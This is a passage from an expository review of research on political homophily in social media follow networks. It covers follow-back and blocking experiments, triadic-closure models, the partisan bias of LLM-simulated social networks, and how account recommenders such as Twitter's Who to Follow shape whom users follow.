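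The preference also appears outside the United States. In *Rooting for the same team*, Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant’Anna (2023) ran a similar experiment with 4,620 politically active Brazilians around the 2022 presidential election. The experimental accounts signalled support for Lula or Bolsonaro, for a football club, or for both. Club supporters in Brazil are not sharply divided by politics or class, which makes clubs a useful comparison. Among accounts that signalled only a candidate or only a club, a shared candidate raised follow-backs by 20 percentage points, to about 2.2 times the rate for the opposing candidate, and a shared club raised them by 13 percentage points.

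Users also cared less about a shared club when the account showed a political preference. Sharing a club added 13 points when the account showed no politics, 8.5 when it supported the user's candidate, and only 4 when it supported the opponent. Two people with plenty in common may therefore fail to connect once one of them shows support for a candidate. The preference for co-partisans declined slightly after the election, which Ajzenman and colleagues attribute to people thinking less about politics.

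### Wanting the posts or wanting the person

A user may follow back a co-partisan to receive agreeable posts, or to be connected to a like-minded person. Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, tried to separate these motives. In early 2023 they used six accounts to follow 3,013 Twitter users. Three accounts looked human and three were openly presented as bots, with a Democratic, a Republican and a neutral version of each.

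A bot that retweets Fox News offers a Republican much the same posts as a human-looking account that also retweets it, but no person to connect with. If users only wanted the posts, an account's party should affect their decision to follow it about equally for bots and human-looking accounts. This assumes that people expect equally useful posts from both, and in a pretest with 367 people the researchers found no difference in how informative the accounts seemed.

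Users were 17.9 percentage points more likely to follow back a co-partisan than a counter-partisan when the account looked human, and 4.7 points more likely when it was a declared bot. Some of the preference is therefore about content, since it persists when there is no person to befriend, but most of it seems to depend on the account appearing to belong to a person.

The experiment does not establish that the motive is exactly three quarters social. Users followed bots back less often overall, which leaves less room for a gap between the parties. When the researchers compared relative rather than absolute differences, the contrast between humans and bots was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Mosleh and colleagues also acknowledge that social motives include more than friendship. For example, a Democrat may want political news from other Democrats because she trusts them to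 pick it.

The neutral accounts let the researchers separate attraction to one's own side from aversion to the other. Compared with a neutral human-looking account, a co-partisan gained 8 points and a counter-partisan lost 10, and the two effects did not differ significantly. On these figures, removing all aversion to the other side would still leave about half of the gap between co-partisans and counter-partisans.

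Less political users, by contrast, may avoid the other party while doing little to seek out their own. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked 990 people with Twitter accounts to imagine that a stranger had followed them. Compared with a neutral stranger, a stranger from the other party scored 20 points lower, and one from their own party scored 6 points higher, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Among respondents who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, attraction to their own party was stronger and again statistically indistinguishable in size from aversion to the other party.

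Respondents who disliked the other party more, or held more extreme positions on issues, followed back accounts with no visible politics less often, though they followed back co-partisans about as often as other respondents did. Such people may need to see that an account shares their politics before they follow it. But among respondents who followed back a counter-partisan and explained why, 66% mentioned curiosity.

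### Blocking

Users can also block an account. On Twitter at the time of these experiments, a block kept the account's posts out of the user's timeline and prevented the account from following or messaging the user. Someone who ignores a stranger may come across them again and change their mind, but a block makes that unlikely. Blocking therefore reduces later exposure as well as expressing a preference.

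*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments on blocking. In December 2020, the researchers followed 2,010 users who had posted hashtags supporting Trump or Biden. These users were about 12 times as likely to block a counter-partisan as a co-partisan. The gap was 5.7 percentage points, which implies that users blocked about 6% of counter-partisans and 0.5% of co-partisans.

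The 12-fold ratio is less certain than the existence of a gap. With about 1,000 users in each group, the 0.5% who blocked a co-partisan were around five people, and five more would have halved the ratio. In the second experiment, in spring 2022, the researchers added a neutral account. (The paper gives the sample as 2,003 users, but its statistical tests correspond to 4,000.) Users were 4.3 times as likely to block a counter-partisan account as a neutral one, and they blocked co-partisans about as often as neutral accounts. Unlike the follow-backs, the blocks therefore reflect aversion to the other side, with no extra leniency towards one's own.

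Democrats and Republicans did differ in blocking. In the first experiment, Democrats were 26 times as likely to block a Republican account as a Democratic one, while Republicans were about 3 times as likely to block a Democratic account as a Republican one. In the second, which compared opposing accounts with neutral ones, the ratios were much closer: Democrats were 4.4 times as likely to block a Republican account as a neutral one, and Republicans were 3.6 times as likely to block a Democratic account as a neutral one. The absolute difference between the parties was still large because Democrats blocked more accounts in general. The published coefficients imply that Democrats blocked roughly 14% of Republican accounts and 3% of neutral ones, while Republicans blocked roughly 4% of Democratic accounts and 1% of neutral ones.

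Martel and colleagues think Democrats were reacting more to what the Republican accounts posted than to the accounts' party. All the partisan accounts retweeted news outlets and politicians from their own side, but the Republican accounts' retweets scored worse for reliability and were more slanted and somewhat more toxic. In a follow-up survey experiment, 606 Twitter users saw profiles without any posts. They were still about three times as likely to block a counter-partisan profile as a neutral one, but the difference between Democrats and Republicans was no longer significant and was significantly smaller than in the field experiment. In another survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they would block people for false, nasty or racist posts, while Republicans were more likely to say they would block people for "woke" posts or posts that question God's existence.

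This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers did not vary the accounts' posts independently of party, and people may answer a survey more politely than they behave on Twitter. If the explanation is right, the size of the asymmetry depends partly on which outlets the researchers chose for their accounts to retweet.

The reasons people gave for blocking also suggest that content mattered. Across two of the survey experiments, 96 respondents chose to block the account. The most common reason, given by 27%, was that they never wanted to see its posts. Only 5% said they never wanted the account to see their own posts.

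### Attraction to accounts more extreme than oneself

Counting follows by party doesn't distinguish moderate supporters from strong ones. In *Attraction to politically extreme users on social media*, Zimmerman, Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed 388 American Twitter users three invented profiles: a neutral one, a moderate supporter of the participant's party and a strong supporter. Participants said they were more likely to follow back the strong supporter than the moderate one.

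That could mean that many participants were strong supporters themselves and preferred people like them. The researchers therefore had participants place themselves and each profile on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The further a profile was from the participant, the less the participant wanted to follow it, which is consistent with a preference for similar people. But interest fell more slowly with distance for profiles more extreme than the participant than for more moderate ones. Zimmerman and colleagues call this preference for more extreme profiles "acrophily". Participants also rated strong supporters as more confident, more intelligent and closer to their party's mainstream, which may partly explain their appeal.

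Real follow-backs support this less clearly. In the 842-user experiment, strongly partisan accounts were followed back no more often overall than mildly partisan ones, although an exploratory analysis suggested that they appealed more to strongly partisan users. The results may differ because Zimmerman and colleagues showed each participant all three profiles, while users on Twitter received a single notification and had nothing to compare it with.

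The researchers also examined 3.9 million retweet ties between Twitter users on the same political side. They compared the real network with a simulated one in which people retweeted whoever was closest to them politically. Liberals retweeted someone more extreme than themselves 47% of the time, compared with 33% in the simulation, and conservatives did so 33% of the time, compared with 12%. These figures are harder to interpret as preference, because extreme users tend to be more active and Twitter's algorithms may have promoted them. People may therefore have retweeted them more because they saw them more. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that they can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the algorithm.

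### How far the results carry

In all the field experiments, a stranger followed the user first. Some people follow back out of courtesy or to keep a new follower, which takes one click. Someone who looks up a senator's account has neither motive, because the senator will almost certainly not follow back. The preference for co-partisans could be stronger when people seek out accounts themselves, since they care more about those accounts. It could also be weaker, since they may want to know what an opponent is saying.

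Party was also unusually visible in the American experiments, whose profiles displayed it prominently and revealed little else. Most people online mention things like their job or family but do not state how they vote. Random assignment ensures that party is not mixed up with other real differences between the accounts, but users can still infer a stranger's religion, education or likely posts from the word "Trump". The experiments therefore measure the effect of a party label together with everything people infer from it. The Brazilian experiment provides some evidence that prominence alone does not explain the effect of politics. Ajzenman and colleagues signalled politics with a hashtag in the biography and a single retweet. They signalled the club in the same ways and also with the profile picture, yet politics had the larger effect.

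The participants were far more political than most users. Those in the American field experiments had retweeted partisan news channels or posted campaign hashtags, while most users in Wojcieszak and colleagues' random sample followed no political elites. The human-looking accounts in the two later American papers all presented as white men.

The size of the preference varied a good deal even among political users, as the gaps between co-partisan and counter-partisan accounts show:

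| Field experiment | Users | Gap in follow-backs (points) | Gap in blocks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosleh and colleagues, US, published 2021 | 842 | 9 | not reported |
| Martel and colleagues, US, December 2020 | 2,010 | 5 | 6 |
| Martel and colleagues, US, spring 2022 | about 4,000 | 13 | 7 |
| Ajzenman and colleagues, Brazil, late 2022 | 4,620 | 20 | 12 |
| Mosleh and colleagues, US, early 2023, human-looking accounts only | 1,501 | 18 | not reported |

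The experiments differed in their accounts, users and political season, so the table doesn't show a trend. The results support using three to one as a rough estimate of the preference among politically active users, rather than as a constant. The most recent experiment ended in February 2023, before Twitter was renamed X and before much of the change in who uses it.

### From a preference to a share of homophily

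The experiments show that a stranger's visible party affects whether politically active users follow back. Recommendation algorithms cannot explain this effect, because the researchers chose which accounts followed which users. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that an algorithm might have to work actively against users' preferences to make networks less partisan. They can fairly infer that merely ceasing to favour like-minded accounts might not be enough.

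But an experiment that makes exposure equal cannot measure how much unequal exposure contributes to like-minded following outside the experiment. Consider a user in an evenly split population whose follows are 90% like-minded, or 9 to 1. Different combinations of preference and exposure could produce that ratio. If the three-to-one preference applied to all of this user's follows, the user would have met co-partisans at odds of 3 to 1, and preference and exposure would have contributed equally. With the Brazilian ratio of 2.2, those odds would have been about 4 to 1, so exposure would have contributed more. If people were nine times as likely to follow a co-partisan among the accounts they seek out, exposure could have been even.

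This uncertainty affects how to interpret follows of political elites. The list Wojcieszak and colleagues used contained far more liberal accounts than conservative ones. If users had come across the listed accounts at random, liberals would have needed to prefer like-minded accounts by about 3.6 to 1 to produce their share of like-minded follows, which is close to the experimental figure. Conservatives would have needed a preference of about 18 to 1. The experiments found no such difference between the parties in follow-backs, so conservatives probably came across conservative elites much more often than they would have at random, or were much choosier about elites than about strangers.

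## How shared contacts narrow the accounts people meet

Users come across many new accounts through the ones they already follow, for example when a followed account reposts or answers a stranger. If most of the accounts a user follows belong to co-partisans, most of these strangers may be co-partisans too. Earlier follows can therefore create the unequal exposure that the follow-back experiments removed, and each new follow can make later exposure slightly more unequal.

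### New ties in a university's e-mail

Kossinets and Watts looked for this process in the e-mail logs of a large American university. Its 30,396 regular users, who included students, professors and staff, exchanged 7.16 million messages in 270 days. The researchers counted two people as tied if each had written to the other in the past 60 days. They updated the network every day and noted new ties. They also counted how many of six traits each pair shared: gender, age, status (such as student or professor), field, year at the university, and whether they came from the United States.

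About 60% of new ties formed between people who already had a mutual contact (triadic closure), and about 30% formed between people who shared a class, mailing list or other group (focal closure). Some ties counted as both. On any given day, two people with a mutual contact were roughly 30 times as likely to form a tie as two people one step further apart.

Much of the apparent preference for similar people arose because similar people were already near each other. Overall, each additional shared trait multiplied the odds of a new tie by 1.9, so a pair with all six traits in common had about 50 times the odds of a pair with none. The factor was 1.3 among pairs with a mutual contact. Among pairs who shared a group it was close to 1, meaning no effect, even though people within a group still differed enough for a preference to show.

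Similar people may have been close in the network because of earlier preferences. Kossinets and Watts checked this by repeating the analysis one step earlier, looking at which pairs acquired a mutual contact. Each shared trait multiplied the odds by about 1.6 overall, by 1.2 for pairs who were three steps apart, and by 1 (no change) for pairs who shared a group. Earlier closeness again explained much of the effect.

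Groups were a partial exception. Among pairs who shared no group in the autumn, each common trait multiplied the odds of sharing one in the spring by 2.6. Among pairs who already shared a group, each common trait multiplied those odds by 1.3. People may join groups to be with others like themselves or because their degree requires it, and researchers cannot tell these reasons apart using the logs.

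Kossinets and Watts suggest that even a weak preference for similar people could produce strong homophily over many "generations" of tie formation. They present this as speculation and name some limits on the process. A few ties always form between distant people, colleagues have to write to each other whatever their traits, and an already sorted network has little room for more sorting. Their data contained no political views, and an e-mail tie required a reply, while a follow does not. Applying the result to political follows therefore requires an argument about how the process works.

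### A worked example with two equal parties

Suppose two parties are equally large and users accept co-partisans three times as readily as counter-partisans, roughly as in the follow-back experiments. If users meet accounts at random, 75% of those they follow will be co-partisans.

Now suppose that all users replace their follows, and that they find the new accounts only among those that their current contacts follow. Let h be the current like-minded share. A contact's contact can be like-minded in two ways. Either the contact is a co-partisan and follows another co-partisan, which has probability h × h, or the contact is a counter-partisan who follows someone from the user's side, which has probability (1 − h) × (1 − h). The chance that a contact's contact is like-minded is therefore

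m = h² + (1 − h)²

When 75% of users' follows are like-minded (h = 0.75), the like-minded share of their contacts' contacts, m, is 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5%. Users therefore meet like-minded accounts at odds of 5 to 3. Their three-to-one preference for such accounts raises the odds to 5 to 1, so 83% of their new follows are like-minded. In the next round, 72% of contacts' contacts are like-minded, and the like-minded share of follows rises to 89%. Over further rounds this share approaches 100%, although users' preferences stay the same.

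Meeting accounts through shared contacts can also make a user's network more mixed, because the 62.5% like-minded share, though higher than the 50% users would meet at random, is lower than the 75% among accounts they already follow. If users followed their contacts' contacts without regard to party, the like-minded share would fall to 62.5% in the next round and to 53% in the one after.

The table shows several combinations, all starting from 75%:

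| Source of new accounts | Three-to-one preference applies to | Share after one round | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | all accounts | 75% | 75% |
| Half random, half contacts' contacts | all accounts | 79% | 82% |
| All contacts' contacts | all accounts | 83% | 100% |
| Half random, half contacts' contacts | random accounts only | 69% | 65% |
| All contacts' contacts | no accounts | 62.5% | 50% |

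How strongly users select by party among their contacts' contacts determines whether following these accounts changes the like-minded share of their network. If that share is 75%, a preference of 1.8 to 1 for like-minded accounts would leave it unchanged. A stronger preference would raise it and a weaker one would lower it.

### A model in which closure amplifies homophily

*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) studies this process with a more general model. At each step, the model picks a person at random and proposes a new contact. With probability c, the proposal is someone connected to one of the person's existing contacts, and otherwise it is anyone in the network. The person accepts with probability s if the two belong to the same group and 1 − s if they do not. Whoever gains a tie loses one of their existing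 ties at random, so the total number of ties stays constant.

For two equal groups with the same preference, the chances that a step creates a tie within a group or between groups are

within: s × [c × m + (1 − c) / 2]

between: (1 − s) × [c × (1 − m) + (1 − c) / 2]

Here m is again the chance that a contact's contact is like-minded. The network settles when new ties have the same mix as existing ones. In the table, the rows where the preference applies to all accounts use s = 0.75, a three-to-one preference, with c equal to 0, ½ and 1.

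Asikainen and colleagues also used the model to estimate how strong a preference would produce the homophily in real networks, including the network of political blogs that Adamic and Glance collected. For the blogs, s must be about 0.91 without closure, which means that bloggers accepted their own side roughly ten times as readily as the other. If all new links came through closure, s must be only about 0.66, or two to one. Closure could thus account for up to 60% of the apparent preference, measured as the distance of s from the neutral value of 0.5.

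That upper limit depends heavily on the model. With closure alone and two equal parties, complete separation is the only balanced state once the preference reaches two to one. The model therefore gives an estimate below two to one for any such network that still has some links between the parties, whether 80% or 99% of its links are like-minded. The estimate for the blogs is close to this limit, so it is weak evidence about what bloggers preferred.

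A mixture of sources fits the experiments better. In an evenly split network where 90% of ties are like-minded, 82% of contacts' contacts are like-minded. If users found 78% of new accounts this way and the rest at random, they would meet three like-minded accounts for every opposing one, just enough for a three-to-one preference to keep the share of like-minded ties at 90%. Closure could account for all the unequal exposure such a network needs, but this calculation does not show that it does.

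Closure does not always amplify homophily. Asikainen and colleagues found amplification for both groups in the blogs, in friendships between two graduating classes on Facebook, and in contacts between boys and girls at a primary school. In a music-sharing network and a mobile phone network, both divided by gender, closure could explain part of the homophily among women but seemed to hide some of men's preference for their own gender. When closure is frequent or the groups are unequal, one group can become a core that members of the other mostly connect to, even though both groups prefer their own members.

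A network's past can limit the effect of a change in preferences. Suppose two parties have separated completely and people meet others only through their existing contacts. Even if everyone stopped caring about party, nobody would meet anyone from the other side. Asikainen and colleagues conclude that attempts to reduce segregation should start early. Their model leaves out changes of opinion and every source of contacts other than closure and chance, and their estimates assume that each network has already settled.

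### Why closure can also reduce segregation

Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, find that linking people who share a contact can reduce segregation rather than increase it. They start with a random network in which any two people from the same group have one probability of being linked and any two from different groups have another. They then link a randomly chosen pair of unlinked people who have a mutual contact. They prove that in large networks this raises the expected share of ties between groups if and only if the network is homophilous.

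In the worked example, 25% of existing ties cross party lines, but 37.5% of the possible ties to contacts' contacts do, so adding one of these possible ties at random makes the network more mixed on average. Closure can also increase mixing in dense networks because many similar people with a mutual contact already have a tie, so the remaining pairs are more often dissimilar. Linking two people at random would mix the network even more, since half of such ties would cross party lines. Whether closure reduces segregation therefore depends partly on whether it is compared with the existing network or with random linking.

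Abebe and colleagues find a similar effect in a growing network, using a model by the economists Matthew Jackson and Brian Rogers. Each newcomer links to some similar and some dissimilar people, then to some of those people's contacts. If every newcomer picks six people from their own group and two from the other, and adds no further links, 75% of ties are like-minded. If every newcomer also adds eight of those people's contacts, six through the similar people and two through the dissimilar ones, their formula gives a long-run share of 67%.

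They also reran the model by Asikainen and colleagues with one change. People still favoured their own group among random candidates, but accepted their contacts' contacts regardless of group. With this change, more closure reduced segregation. In the table, the half-and-half mixture settles at 65% instead of 82%.

Abebe and colleagues argue that "triadic closure" should refer only to the effect of having a mutual contact, with preference for one's own group treated as an additional influence. This is a sensible way to isolate closure in theory. On a follow network, however, a user who discovers an account through a repost can still see its politics before deciding whether to follow it. Asikainen and colleagues' model is closer to that situation, provided that users remain selective about accounts with which they share a contact.

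Users may be less selective about accounts that share a contact with them than about strangers. In the university e-mail data, each shared trait multiplied the odds of a tie by about 2 for people at least five steps apart, but by only 1.3 for people with a mutual contact. These traits did not include party, and similar strangers may also have met in ways the logs missed, so the 1.3 is not directly comparable with the break-even preference of 1.8. An experiment that varied both an account's party and whether it had a mutual contact with the user would measure how strongly users prefer their own party among accounts that share a contact with them.

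Abebe and colleagues also tested their theory on more than 1.5 million scientific papers from 2015 to 2020. A citation counts as a tie, and closure means citing a paper found through another paper's references. They estimate that closure was responsible for 3–5% of the mixing between fields, a small effect in the direction they predicted. Researchers also have professional reasons to cite other fields, while few users have a comparable reason to follow political opponents.

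### What a visible mutual contact does

People with a mutual contact are more likely to form ties with each other, but they also often share interests and surroundings, so the contact itself may not be the cause. Mosleh, Eckles and Rand separated these explanations in a field experiment on X, reported in *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025).

MIT Sloan's *The invisible handshake* (2025) describes how researchers created human-looking accounts that followed ordinary active users, some of whom followed back. The researchers then found people who followed one of these users but had no other connection to the experimental account. The account followed these people too, and the researchers recorded who followed it back.

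For some of these people, the researchers left Bob's follow in place, so anyone who visited the account's profile could see that Bob followed it. For others, they first removed the connection by blocking and then unblocking Bob. In further comparisons, they used a different account that Bob did not follow.

A visible mutual contact raised follow-backs by 35%. The effect was larger among people who had interacted more with that contact, which suggests that people gave more weight to contacts they knew better.

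The increase was much smaller than earlier observational studies would suggest. In the university's e-mail network, for example, people with a mutual contact were about 30 times as likely to form a tie as people one step further apart. The settings are too different to compare exactly. The e-mail figure also reflects how often people met and what else they had in common, whereas everyone in the experiment encountered the account in the same way.

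The preference for mutual contacts adds little to political homophily in the worked example. Half the accounts users meet are contacts of their contacts, and users follow these accounts 35% more readily while still preferring co-partisans by three to one. This raises the long-run like-minded share only from 82% to about 84%. Closure has a larger effect through whom users meet, and a platform can strengthen that effect by suggesting contacts of contacts.

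### Simulated users and their limits

Simulations can follow a network from its first tie, which is rarely possible on a real platform. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. They based the users' profiles, including party affiliation, on respondents to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about the news, repost something or follow someone.

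The users formed partisan clusters. Over five runs, the average E-I index was −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a group. The index for the political blogs of 2005 was nearly the same, at −0.82. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that reposts help to build the follow network, because users discover accounts when someone they follow reposts them. If users mostly repost their own side, their followers will mostly discover accounts on that side.

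The platform used a simple feed algorithm. Half of each ten-post timeline came from followed accounts, and the other half consisted of popular posts from accounts the user did not follow. Homophily did not fall when the researchers showed recent posts in place of popular ones, so the clusters did not require popularity ranking.

Larooij and Törnberg also tried showing users more posts from the other party, which had little effect on whom they followed. Favouring posts that expressed empathy or reasoning helped most, but the E-I index was still −0.74, meaning about 87% of follows were within the same group. These results are hard to explain if the simulated users clustered mainly because they seldom encountered the other side. A strong preference for co-partisans built into the language model would explain the results more easily.

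There is independent evidence that language models have such a preference. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, asked models to choose friends for 50 invented Americans, described by gender, age, race, religion and party. In one version the model saw only these descriptions, and in another it also saw the friendships formed so far. The researchers compared the share of cross-party ties with the share expected by chance, and with a published figure for Twitter:

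| Network | Cross-party ties, compared with chance | Like-minded share this implies in an evenly split population |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, descriptions only | 82% fewer | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, descriptions and existing friendships | 66% fewer | 83% |
| Twitter | 47% fewer | 74% |

Two stronger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, created no cross-party friendships. The Twitter figure may be too high for ordinary users, because it comes from people who followed politicians. Although the artificial networks were far too partisan, they resembled real friendship networks in other respects, such as how many ties they had and how often two friends of one person were also friends.

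Party remained the strongest influence when Chang and colleagues shuffled the traits so that party no longer correlated with race or religion. When they asked the model to explain its choices, it mentioned party in 87% of cases and religion, the next most common reason, in 43%. Adding hobbies did not help, because the models invented partisan ones, such as "social justice", which they gave to 62.5% of Democrats and almost no Republicans. Chang and colleagues suspect that the models learned this emphasis on party from polarised text online.

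This weakens the simulation by Larooij and Törnberg as evidence about people. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini. Two other models produced similar patterns, but models trained on similar text may share the same exaggeration. The simulation does show that partisan clusters can form without a complex algorithm when users have strong partisan preferences, but the blogs of 2005 had already shown something similar with real people. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point and warn that such simulations are hard to validate.

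*When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) also finds more homophily in LLM-generated networks than in real ones. Party had the most influence on ties under three of the four methods it tested, and political homophily hardly changed with the language of the instructions. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compares simulated people's contacts with what the corresponding survey respondents said about their own. Networks with similar overall political assortativity could give the same person quite different mixes of partisan contacts, so matching a real network's homophily is not enough to reproduce whom individuals encounter.

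Language-model users can sometimes give accurate results. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed extra news posts to 11,388 of them and an unmodified feed to another 2,447. The extra posts increased engagement with news, as a similar intervention had done with human participants. But the study tested responses to news, and a model could get those right while still exaggerating how much party affects whom people follow.

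## What account recommenders do to follow networks

Twitter users were already finding accounts through their contacts when the platform began suggesting accounts in the summer of 2010. Twitter announced that the suggestions would depend on several factors, including the people a user followed and the people those accounts followed. The feature, which became known as "Who to Follow", in effect automated triadic closure. By the time Twitter had 240 million active users, more than one in eight new connections came directly from these suggestions, according to *The Who-To-Follow System at Twitter*.

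### How Twitter found and ranked accounts

*WTF: The Who to Follow Service at Twitter* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013) describes the first version of the system. Its main algorithm worked in three steps.

Twitter's Who to Follow service first built what its engineers called the user's "circle of trust", the roughly 500 accounts that random walks starting from the user reached most often. Each walk moved to a random account the user followed, then to a random account which that one followed, and so on, with some chance at each step of jumping back to the user.

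The algorithm then collected everyone whom members of the circle followed. These accounts were the candidates.

Finally, it ranked the candidates using SALSA, a method from web search. A second random walk went back and forth between the circle and the candidates. From a candidate, it moved to a random member of the circle who followed that candidate, then to a random candidate whom this member followed. The candidates it visited most often ranked highest.

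Each candidate's score is proportional to the number of circle members who follow it, provided the second walk runs long enough and the circle and the candidates form one connected network. This lets us work out how the ranking affects a partisan user.

Suppose the user's circle contains 400 co-partisans and 100 counter-partisans. If 30% of the co-partisans and 10% of the counter-partisans follow a commentator from the user's side, that commentator has 130 followers in the circle. An equally popular commentator from the other side, with the percentages reversed, has 70. A system that chose between them at random, in proportion to these counts, would suggest the co-partisan 65% of the time, while one that always chose the higher count would do so every time. Ranking can therefore make suggestions much more one-sided than the contacts they come from.

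Popularity can also have the opposite effect. If the opposing commentator were twice as popular on both sides, 140 members of the circle would follow them, more than would follow the co-partisan.

The same walk also ranked the members of the circle by their similarity to the user. Gupta and colleagues considered these accounts good suggestions too, citing "the homophily principle". They were thinking mainly of shared interests, such as basketball, but the method does not distinguish an interest in basketball from support for a party.

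The standard version blended about 20 algorithms. The engineers compared them by the share of suggestions that users accepted and by how much users later engaged with the accounts they accepted. Neither measure refers to politics, but if users accept co-partisans more readily, an algorithm that suggests more of them will tend to do better on the first measure.

New users had few follows on which to base suggestions, so Twitter added separate algorithms for them that responded to follows as they happened. One possible method was to pick suggestions from a joint circle of trust for the user and the accounts the user had just followed. The first few follows could then shape many of the later suggestions.

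### What is known of present systems

Platforms now publish outlines of their recommenders but do not say how much each factor counts. According to X's *Account Recommendations* page as of July 2024, the system gathers candidates from several sources, filters them, and ranks the rest by how likely the user is to follow them and engage with them. It uses phone and email contacts, location, language, follows, likes, reposts and profile views, among many other signals. Political leaning is not on the list, but a user's follows and reposts often reveal it.

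Instagram's recommender uses shared contacts and popularity, as Twitter's did in 2010. Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, updated in March 2025, lists three sources of candidates: followers of the accounts a user already follows, accounts popular in the user's region, and accounts related to topics the user has recently engaged with. When ranking candidates, Instagram considers how many mutual friends they have with the user and how many followers they have. It also predicts whether the suggested account will follow the user back.

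Users can avoid some of this. X offers non-personalised suggestions in the European Union, and Meta offers them on Instagram under "Discover more accounts".

Outsiders cannot easily check how X recommends accounts today. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, maintains a public code repository for X, last updated in September 2026, but describes it as the algorithm behind the For You feed, which ranks posts rather than suggesting accounts to follow.

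### What changed when Twitter launched "Who to Follow"

Twitter introduced its account recommendation feature to all users within about a week, starting on July 30, 2010. Because it released no other major product at the time, researchers could compare the network just before and just after the launch. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) reports that users created an average of 7.7 million new ties a day in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million in the four weeks after, a 22% increase.

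This before-and-after comparison is better than counting clicks on the "Follow" button. Click counts include some users who would have found the account anyway and miss others who see a suggestion and follow the account later without clicking. However, Su and colleagues note that some of the extra ties might have formed eventually without the feature.

Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before, and the increase was greatest for the largest accounts. The rate rose by about 15% for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and by about 50% for those with more than 100,000.

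One might suspect that the algorithm suggested famous accounts disproportionately often. Su and colleagues proved a theorem that points to a different explanation. They modelled a friend-of-friend recommender as a walk of two random steps, from the user to an account the user follows and then to an account followed by that one. In a random network where each account has a fixed number of followers and follows,

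chance of suggesting account j to user i = (followers of j / all follow links) × (1 − ε)

Here ε is a tiny correction for walks that return to the user. For a user with equal numbers of followers and follows in a network with a billion links, ε is about one in a billion.

The system suggests accounts roughly in proportion to how many followers they have. In a random network, the second step of the walk is about equally likely to follow any link, so an account that receives 1% of all links gets about 1% of the suggestions. An account with ten times as many followers as another gets only about ten times as many suggestions.

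Suggestions in these proportions would raise everyone's follower count by the same percentage. The largest accounts' growth rates rose proportionally more because those accounts had been growing more slowly. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. If suggestions added 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the larger accounts would grow 50% faster and the smaller ones 17% faster, which is close to what happened.

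In October 2015, users also followed suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. By then, Twitter was suggesting very popular accounts somewhat less often per follower than others, probably to increase variety. The acceptance figures come from five years after the launch, so they support the explanation but don't prove that users behaved the same way in 2010.

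The structure of the network changed only slightly after Twitter began suggesting accounts. The share of new ties that users eventually reciprocated fell from 38% to 36%, since famous accounts seldom follow back. The share that closed at least one triangle, by linking a user to someone with whom they already shared a contact, rose from 72% to 75%. Most new ties already closed a triangle before the suggestions began. The feature did favour accounts with many shared contacts, and the median number of triangles that a new tie closed rose from five to seven.

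Su and colleagues did not measure politics, and their theorem cannot show the effect on political homophily because it assumes a random network, which has no partisan clusters. Their figures do limit how much the launch could have changed political homophily at first. Suppose that every follow was between partisans and that 75% of the original 7.7 million daily ties were like-minded. The like-minded share of new ties would have risen to 80% if the extra 1.8 million were all like-minded, or fallen to 70% if they were evenly mixed. This assumes that the suggestions did not replace any other ties. Later effects could have been larger, because each accepted suggestion influenced the next ones.

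### An audit during the 2022 midterms

Duskin and colleagues directly measured the politics of the accounts Twitter suggested. They created twenty automated accounts, four for each of five close US Senate races. In each race, two accounts started by following the Republican candidate and two by following the Democrat. The accounts had blank profiles and never posted or liked anything.

Twice a day, one account in each pair followed everyone in its "Who to Follow" box except advertisers, typically four to six accounts. The other account ignored the suggestions. Twice a day, it looked at the 200 latest tweets from the accounts it followed and picked six accounts to follow from those they had retweeted, favouring the ones that appeared most often.

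The automated accounts started on September 21, 2022, and their follow networks grew for three to eight weeks. The comparison sample was 100 recent followers of each of the ten candidates, and 928 of these 1,000 followers remained available. Each automated account stopped adding accounts when it followed as many as the typical real follower of its candidate.

To label the accounts that these users and automated accounts followed, Duskin and colleagues first identified 6,721 political influencers as left- or right-leaning. They labelled an account left-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets of these influencers were of left-leaning ones, and used the same threshold for right-leaning accounts. They labelled all other accounts neutral, including those that retweeted no political content.

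| Candidate followed | How the other follows came about | Own-side share of follows | Reported E-I index | 1 − 2 × own-side share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Every suggestion | 19.6% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Republican | Accounts that contacts retweeted | 78.9% | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Republican | Real users' follows | 42.5% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Democrat | Every suggestion | 40.5% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Democrat | Accounts that contacts retweeted | 51.2% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
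| Democrat | Real users' follows | 46.7% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

For both parties, the own-side share was lowest among the accounts that accepted every suggestion and highest among those that followed retweets. The gap was 59 points for Republican candidates and 11 points for Democratic ones.

The accounts that started with a Republican also differed in how many misleading claims about the election they could have seen. During election week, such claims made up 0.21% of the tweets available to accounts that followed suggestions, 0.74% for accounts that followed retweets, and 0.62% for real users. Among accounts that started with a Democrat, the figure was around 0.07% whether they followed suggestions or retweets.

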